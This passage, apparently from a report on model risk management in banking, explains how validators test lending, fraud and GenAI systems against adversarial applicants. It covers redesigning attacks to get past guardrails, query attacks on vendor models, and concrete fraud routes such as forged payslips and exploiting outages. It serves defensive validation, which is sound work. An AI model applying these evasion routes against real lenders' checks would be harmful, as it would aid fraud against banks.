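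Standard sets of test prompts cover only part of the risk. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that testers in a Singapore trial of independent testing used these sets for general problems such as toxic content and data disclosure, but not to judge answers drawn from a company's own documents. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) advises testers not to expect existing test data to be fit for purpose. A bank whose assistant reads payslips will therefore have to write attacks that use payslips.

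The defences to retest are mostly filters and other guardrails. The March 2026 edition of the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* comes with a spreadsheet that describes each guardrail and the stage at which a bank should apply it, according to Rajah & Tann. A validator could use the spreadsheet as a checklist of defences to attack. For each guardrail the bank relies on, the report would show how often the attack succeeds with the guardrail switched off, with it switched on, and after the validator has redesigned the attack to get past it.

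## How the results bear on acceptance

After reading the validation report, the people who decide on a high-tier system can accept it, accept it on conditions, restrict its use, send it back to the developers or refuse it.

A condition adds or changes something outside the model, such as a check on stated income. A restriction narrows the model's job. For example, the lender with the boosted-tree model might let version 4.2 decide only on loans below £5,000, or have loan officers read every application from a self-employed person. Sending the system back makes sense when the developers can fix the fault themselves, for example by dropping a field that applicants can easily falsify. Refusal is appropriate when the system depends mostly on information that applicants can fake and nobody can check.

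Refusing a model is not always the cautious choice, because the lender then keeps its old system, which people can attack too. The Reserve Bank of India's June draft gave several responses to a model whose risk exceeds what the firm will accept: stronger controls, restrictions on use, repair or retirement, with a report to the board's risk committee.

### Four ways to set a limit

Suppose the lender goes further than the validator recommended and verifies every stated income, using payslips for employees and tax returns for the self-employed. The validator repeats her search with this check and reverses 21 of the 1,000 refusals instead of 84. In 19 of the 21 cases, the applicant lies only about their housing costs and job. In the other two, the applicant also overstates their income by less than 2%, a difference the lender ignores. The attack success rate is now 2.1%, with a 95% Wilson interval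 of 1.4% to 3.2%.

The simplest limit is a maximum success rate, say 3%. The lender can check it from the test results alone, without guessing how many attackers there are. But the estimate of 2.1% passes and the upper end of the interval, 3.2%, fails, so the lender also has to decide which of the two the limit applies to. The validator may find up to 30 reversals in 1,000 applications if it applies to the estimate, but only 19 if it applies to the upper end.

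Using the estimate rewards small samples. A system with a true rate of 4% has a 40% chance of passing a test on 50 applications, but only about a 6% chance on 1,000. Using the upper end instead rewards large samples. If the validator found 42 reversals in 2,000 applications, the estimate would still be 2.1%, but the upper end would fall to 2.8% and the system would pass. However, a fixed rate does not reflect what a success costs, and the choice of 3% is arbitrary.

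A limit on expected loss does take account of the cost. On the fraud team's figures (150 to 600 attackers a year, at £4,000 per success), the expected annual loss with the income check is about £13,000 to £50,000, or £8,000 to £77,000 allowing for uncertainty in the success rate. The system would therefore pass if the lender's limit were £100,000. But this result depends on the fraud team's guess. If all 600 attackers were self-employed, the loss would be about £133,000, because 10 of the 21 remaining reversals come from the 180 self-employed people in the sample. The limit also excludes harm to anyone but the lender.

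The lender can instead require the new system to be no easier to attack than the old one, which makes sense if it would otherwise keep the old one. Suppose the old scorecard also declines all 1,000 applications, and an attack designed for it reverses 52 of those decisions. The new system passes easily, with 21 reversals. But the new system has an income check that the old scorecard lacks. When the lender adds the same check to the scorecard, the attack succeeds only 15 times. The improvement therefore came from the check, and the new model may be slightly weaker than the old one, although the difference between 21 and 15 could easily be due to chance.

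A comparison of this kind is little help if the old system was poor or the product is new. Small losses can also add up. If each replacement counts as "no worse" when it is half a percentage point worse than the system it replaces, the fourth replacement can be two points worse than the original.

The strictest limit is that no feasible attack may be profitable. The lender then doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, and can ignore attacks that nobody would bother with. The system fails this limit because 19 applicants can still succeed with lies that cost nothing and that nobody checks. If the lender confirmed employment, the price of a false employer would deter the borrower in the earlier loan example, but not the fraudster. Few lending systems could meet this limit, because a loan is worth much more than most lies cost. The limit is more realistic for small card payments. Even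 if every attack in a test sample fails, the sample can't prove that the system meets the limit.

| Limit | Before the income check (84 reversals) | With the income check (21 reversals) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 3%, using the estimate | Fails at 8.4% | Passes at 2.1% |
| Success rate of 3%, using the upper end | Fails at 10.3% | Fails at 3.2% |
| Expected loss of £100,000 a year | May fail, at £41,000 to £247,000 | Passes, at £8,000 to £77,000 |
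| No worse than the old scorecard (52 reversals) | Fails | Passes |
| No feasible attack that pays | Fails | Fails |

The lender can make a fixed rate less arbitrary by deriving it from a loss it is willing to bear:

maximum success rate = maximum loss ÷ (attackers × loss per success) = £100,000 ÷ (600 × £4,000) = 4.2%.

A limit of 3% corresponds to a loss of £72,000. A board that would accept a loss of £100,000 therefore needs a reason to insist on 3%, such as possible harm to people outside the bank or doubts about the figure of 600. It is best to apply the derived rate to the upper end of the interval, so that the developers gain nothing from a small sample.

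### Setting the limit before the test

With the income check, the system passes three of the five tests in the table. A manager who has seen the results can therefore choose a test that supports either launching the system or blocking it, and defend that choice with a respectable argument. If the lender chooses the limit before the test, managers don't yet know which choice will support the decision they want.

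Besides setting the limit, the lender should record whether it applies to the estimate or the upper end of the interval, what the attacker may change, which groups of applicants it will examine separately, and what happens after a near miss. A validator who sees 3.2% may reasonably want a larger sample. But if she can keep adding applications until the upper end drops below 3%, a weak system has many chances to pass. The lender could decide in advance to test 1,000 applications and, if the result is unclear, exactly 1,000 more. Using a 97.5% interval at both stages would keep the overall risk of wrongly passing a system no higher than with a single test and a 95% interval.

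Suppose the lender had decided to compare the upper end of the interval with the limit and to examine the self-employed separately. The system as a whole narrowly fails. Among the self-employed, the attack succeeds in 10 of 180 cases (5.6%, interval 3.0% to 9.9%). Among everyone else, it succeeds in 11 of 820 (1.3%, interval 0.8% to 2.4%), and the upper end is within the limit. The lender could therefore restrict automatic approval to applicants who are not self-employed and have loan officers decide the other applications.

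This restriction has weaknesses. Self-employed applicants would wait longer for an answer. The staff who read the 84 altered applications would have queried only 19 of them, so the loan officers need evidence beyond the form, such as proof of how long the business has existed. If the lender identifies self-employed applicants by a box on the form, some will tick a different box to avoid the restriction.

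No supervisor is known to have set a numerical pass mark. The EU's AI Act and the American guidance leave firms to set their own thresholds. Mint reports that India's final guidance has no uniform validation standards, tiering matrices or templates, and press accounts of Singapore's guidelines mention no figure. China's voluntary standard is the most likely to contain a pass mark, since it covers criteria for judging results.

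### Testing the system with its controls

The income check is a compensating control, and the figure of 21 reversals is correct only if no forged document gets past it. To test this, the fraud team submits 50 forged payslips and tax returns through the lender's normal channels, and the check accepts 10 of them. The check had prevented 63 reversals, so if it misses a fifth of forgeries, about 13 of those reversals become possible again. The total rises to 34 in 1,000, so even the estimate is above 3%. To keep the total to 30, the check would have to catch about 86% of forgeries.

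The restricted system fails for the same reason. Outside the self-employed group, the check had prevented 33 reversals, and about 7 of them return. The attack then succeeds in about 18 of 820 cases, with an upper end of 3.4%, which is too high to pass. The lender would have to improve the check before launch, perhaps by getting income figures directly from employers' payroll systems, and then repeat the test.

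A validator could not have found this by multiplying the model's failure rate by the check's failure rate, because attackers adapt to controls, as the redesigned attack on the lower payslip trigger showed. Two controls can also share a weakness. A stated income and a forged payslip will agree if the same person wrote both, so comparing them will not reveal the forgery.

The validator should also test outages. Suppose the payroll connection fails on one day in fifty and the lender approves loans without it on those days. An honest applicant has a 2% chance of applying on such a day, but a broker who notices the outage can submit all his clients' applications that day. The lender should suspend automatic approvals until the connection is back, and the validator should switch the connection off during the test to confirm that automatic approvals stop.

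### Who approves the system

The person who decides whether to accept a system needs the authority to delay its launch and should not have a bonus that depends on the launch. India's June draft gave decisions on high-risk models to the board's risk committee. Kumari reports that under the final guidance, the board approves the model risk policy and any material changes to it, while a committee of senior managers approves the high-risk models.

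Senior managers meet more often than directors and are more likely to know whether a payslip check works. But their committee may include the head of lending, who wants to use the new model. A bank that follows the final guidance could let the validator take a disagreement to the board's risk committee, so that the managers cannot simply outvote her.

Singapore's final guidelines make the board and senior management responsible for setting the appetite for AI risk and overseeing it, according to The Business Times. The newspaper does not say who must approve an individual system. The November 2025 proposal called for a dedicated AI committee at institutions with material exposure. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms and related businesses in Asia, objected that most institutions already had committees capable of the work. The final guidelines let institutions use existing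 structures that provide adequate oversight.

In its 2024 recommendations, the authority treated independent review before deployment as good practice for higher-risk AI. Most banks used peer review for lower-risk AI, according to Mondaq. Independence matters in adversarial testing because a colleague of the developers may share their assumptions about what an attacker would try.

International banks may want to approve a model once for several countries. ASIFMA asked Singapore to accept decisions by global or regional committees. According to Mint, India lets foreign banks rely on group policies and processes that are at least as strict as its guidance, although local managers remain accountable. A group policy can reasonably set the method of an adversarial test, but results from one country may not apply in another. If applicants can falsify a figure in one country that a credit bureau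 supplies in another, the bank in the first country needs a new threat model and a new search for adversarial examples.

### Exceptions

Banks sometimes want to use a system that has failed its test or has not finished it. India's June draft would have required firms to decide in advance who may grant an exception, what extra requirements apply and how long the firm has to fix the problem. It would also have required firms to document the reasons for each exception and the board's risk committee to monitor the model more closely. Mint reports that the final guidance lets firms deploy a model before validation in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate controls and approvals. Press accounts of Singapore's guidelines describe no procedure for exceptions.

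The case for an exception is strongest when waiting is dangerous. If criminals have found a way past a bank's fraud model, a partly tested replacement may be safer than keeping the old one for another month. This argument does not apply to a new loan model whose benefit is higher profits.

An exception needs an expiry date, a limit on the possible damage and a condition that ends it early. The lender might allow version 4.2 to approve loans of up to £2,000 for three months, with no more than £500,000 lent in total, and stop at once if the fraud team finds five loans with the same pattern of false answers. It should require new evidence before extending the exception. Three months without problems is not enough, because a borrower who lied may well make the first few payments.

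### When to test again

An approval covers the version that the validator tested, against the attacks known at the time. India's June draft called for new validation after modifications and internal or external triggers, alongside regular reviews. Firms were also to define which changes are material, and any such change would restart validation and approval.

| Event | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
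| Model or control change | The lender lowers the cutoff from 620 to 610 | The full search on the new version |
| New attack | Researchers publish a better search for tree models | The new attack on the version in use |
| New data source | The model starts to use customers' bank transactions | The list of fields an attacker can change, then the full search |
| Incident | Twelve defaulted borrowers had all claimed 26 months in the job | The recorded attack, the threat model and the estimate of attackers |

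A bank that defines a material change by its effect on ordinary accuracy will miss some changes that matter, because an update can leave accuracy the same and still create an easy way to get approved. A safer definition includes any change to the model's weights, thresholds, input fields or surrounding checks.

New data sources can help attackers even when they improve the model. Bank transactions are harder to fake than a figure on a form, but an applicant can ask a friend to send £800 a month and label it salary. After an incident, the lender should search its earlier approvals for the same pattern, since it may have caught only a few of the borrowers who used the trick.

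The supervisor's draft also called for a clear scope for automatic updates and more frequent monitoring of models that have them. If a fraud model retrains automatically overnight, a committee cannot meet to approve every new version. The bank can instead let a new version go live only if a saved set of attacks succeeds against it no more often than the limit allows. Otherwise, it can keep the previous version until someone has reviewed the result.

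### Models the institution cannot inspect

A bank that buys a model may have to test it through queries alone, which limits the strength of the attack. Suppose a vendor charges 5p for each score. An attack with 10,000 queries on each of 1,000 applications would cost £500,000, while one with 1,000 queries on each of 100 applications would cost £5,000. But if the smaller attack never succeeded, the validator could rule out only a success rate above about 3%, and only for that weaker attack. The validator also needs the vendor's permission, because the vendor's security team may mistake thousands of similar queries for a real attack and block them.

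It would be better for the vendor to run a white-box attack on its own premises, using the bank's threat model and applications, while the bank's validator watches. The vendor would not have to hand over the model, and several customers could share the cost. A vendor's certificate is much weaker evidence if it does not state the version, the attacker's limits and the number of cases. For example, a certificate for another bank's selfie check may cover a different phone app.

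Contracts determine how much of this evidence a bank can get. India's June draft called for audit rights for both the firm and its supervisor, and for arrangements to leave the supplier. It also called for the board's risk committee to oversee every purchased model more closely, whatever its tier. The final guidance is more flexible. Mint reports that firms may adjust their contract requirements and supplier checks when information is unavailable, but must identify and address the resulting risks. The firm remains accountable for the model's outcomes.

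Kumari lists back-testing and comparison with set benchmarks among the alternatives that the final guidance allows when a firm cannot see inside a model. Both are useful, but back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis, so a bank that relied on it alone could satisfy the guidance without learning anything about how the model responds to an attacker. The bank can learn some of this by including a query attack when it checks the model's robustness.

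Singapore's final guidelines also leave the institution accountable. The Straits Times reports that before adopting third-party AI, institutions should consider the model's transparency and explainability, and their own contingency plans for unexpected behaviour. According to Lianhe Zaobao, institutions should obtain sufficient assurance from the supplier, assess whether the AI suits its intended use, and apply compensating controls where the assurance falls short. If the risk still exceeds their appetite, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The expectations on third-party AI are part of the phase that begins in October 2028.

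The November 2025 proposal gave more detail on the evidence. Mondaq describes tests in the institution's own use case with its own data, extra "compensatory testing" where the vendor discloses too little, and contract clauses on audit rights and on notice when a supplier introduces AI. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that an institution buys directly, not AI that suppliers use in delivering some other service, arguing that the wider scope would capture a very large number of suppliers. The final statement still holds institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide within the services the institutions deliver, so the authority does not seem to have fully accepted the narrower scope.

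The objection has some merit for a supplier that uses AI to sort its own emails, but much less for a company that checks selfies for a bank. A criminal who fools the check gets an account at the bank, even if the contract describes an "onboarding service" and never mentions a model.

When the evidence remains thin, the bank can limit how much a criminal can gain from a successful attack. It might cap total outgoing payments from each account opened with the vendor's selfie check at £500 until the customer passes a separate check. A criminal who opens 20 accounts could then move at most £10,000 before facing the second check. The bank has to cap the total because a cap on single payments would let a criminal send £499 many times.
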